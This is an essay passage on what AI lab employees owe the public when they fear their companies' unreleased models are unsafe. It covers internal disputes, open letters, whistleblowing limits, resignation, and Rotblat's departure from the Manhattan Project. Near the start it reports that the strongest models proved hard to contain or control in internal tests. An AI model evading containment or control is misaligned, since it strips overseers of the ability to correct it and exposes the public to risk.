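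In November, more than two dozen people told Axios about the arguments inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, and others wanted to stop training new models. Interviews with so few people can't show how common these views are, but the people interviewed were describing systems that almost nobody outside the companies has seen.

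Some insiders would keep the strongest models inside the companies and share what they produce. This could work for some purposes. An unreleased version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone can use the proof without the model. But the public would then know even less about the most dangerous systems, and only a few companies would have access to them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. If so, a company that trains a system it may not be able to control has already imposed a risk on everyone, even if it later decides not to sell the system.

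### What do employees owe?

An engineer who thinks her company is taking too much risk can stay and argue, speak out or leave. Many have tried the first two together. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they didn't ask for an immediate pause. They wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they were asking for a way for the group to decide, which is one of the remedies for the unilateralist's curse.

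In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the employees' letter the most important open letter in years. He reproduces an early count, based on LinkedIn figures, in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Nate Soares was less impressed by the letter, which begins by saying that a better future with AI is "not guaranteed". He pointed out that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, somebody would close the bridge.

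Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so signing it took little courage. Signing also didn't commit the signatories to anything, and they could keep making the models more powerful. Still, politicians can no longer say that only outsiders are worried. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI also used his statement to ask for more openness about training and internal use, which the public needs to have any say.

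Employees have also tried to stop companies from using the excuse that if one refuses, another will do the work. During the Pentagon dispute, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies not to loosen limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* noted that the same companies were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. If the companies had listened, Hegseth would have had fewer suppliers. A joint refusal would have been more useful than one firm's, but it would also have come closer to the veto he was complaining about.

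An employee who speaks to the public is also making a unilateral decision, and how much she should say depends on what others could do with the information. She can usually reveal that a model failed a safety test, because that helps other people decide how to respond, but she should not reveal how to make a virus that the model designed. If a regulator or one of the outside evaluators now working inside the companies can deal with the problem, it makes sense for her to go to them first. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers.

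The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that complaints work better when the person complaining might leave. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. Jan Leike, who had led work on alignment there, resigned the same spring, said publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products, and went to Anthropic. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, his departure made headlines for weeks. All three said why they were leaving. Someone who leaves quietly gives up their influence without telling anyone about their concerns.

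Resigning also changes who makes the decisions. Suppose a committee of nine decides on releases, and five members oppose releasing a model because they are worried about it. If two of the five resign and less worried colleagues replace them, a 5–4 majority against release becomes a 6–3 majority for it. This is a good reason for a worried person with real power to stay. But it is also a convenient one, especially if she owns shares worth several million dollars, and it will seem to apply at every launch. She could guard against using it as an excuse by writing down now which test result or broken promise would make her resign, and giving the list to a friend who doesn't work in AI.

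Staying is harder to defend for engineers who mainly make models more capable, because they have little say over releases and their work brings the danger closer. If an engineer believes that nobody knows how to control the system she is building, she should at least ask to work on controlling it instead, and refuse to continue if the company says no. Her replacement, if there is one, will probably be a little slower or less experienced, since otherwise the company would have hired that person first.

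Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, helped start Britain's atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany was building a bomb, and he later joined the Manhattan Project. In late 1944 he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left. His colleagues had much the same information about Germany, but nearly all of them stayed, and they tested the bomb seven months later. Rotblat then spent half a century bringing scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss arms control, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for this work.
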